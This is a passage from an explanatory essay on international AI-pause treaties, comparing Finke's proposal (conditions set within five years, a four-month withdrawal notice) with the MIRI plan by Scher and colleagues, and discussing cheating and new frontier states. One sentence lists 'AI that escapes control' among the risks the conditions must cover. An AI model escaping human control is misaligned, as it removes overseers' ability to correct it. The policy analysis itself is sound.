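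Finke therefore recommends that a new organization work out the conditions during the first five years of the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

The weakness of this plan is that a country that wants to resume can refuse to agree. Scher and colleagues at MIRI take the opposite approach. Their limits stay in place, possibly for decades, until researchers have been solving safety problems successfully for several years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments would both have to approve a permanent increase in the limits, so either could prolong the pause. Their plan is safer if governments comply, but a state that sees no way to end the pause has more reason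 to cheat or leave.

### Leaving early, and new states at the frontier

Many treaties let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members do not accept its withdrawal as valid.

Finke would include a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might approach the frontier. In Finke's scenario, such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest frontier data center so far was built in about four months. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal so that members would be free to train again by the time the new data center opened. This is shorter than the notice period in most of the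 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

A four-month notice period would be far too long if the other country had cheated. If the United States had to wait four months to restart training after catching China cheating, the last workable month in Gan's main example would fall from 18.9 to about 4. An agreement should therefore let a country restart immediately when inspectors confirm a violation, and require notice only when a country leaves for other reasons.

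Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. If either country left the agreement to stay ahead of that newcomer, the two would be racing each other again. They could instead cut off the newcomer's supply of chips or offer it a reason to join. Under Plan A, countries that follow the rules get data centers on their territory, access to the best models and a share of the wealth AI creates. If that failed, the two countries could agree to raise the training limit just enough to stay ahead, while inspectors continued to check both.
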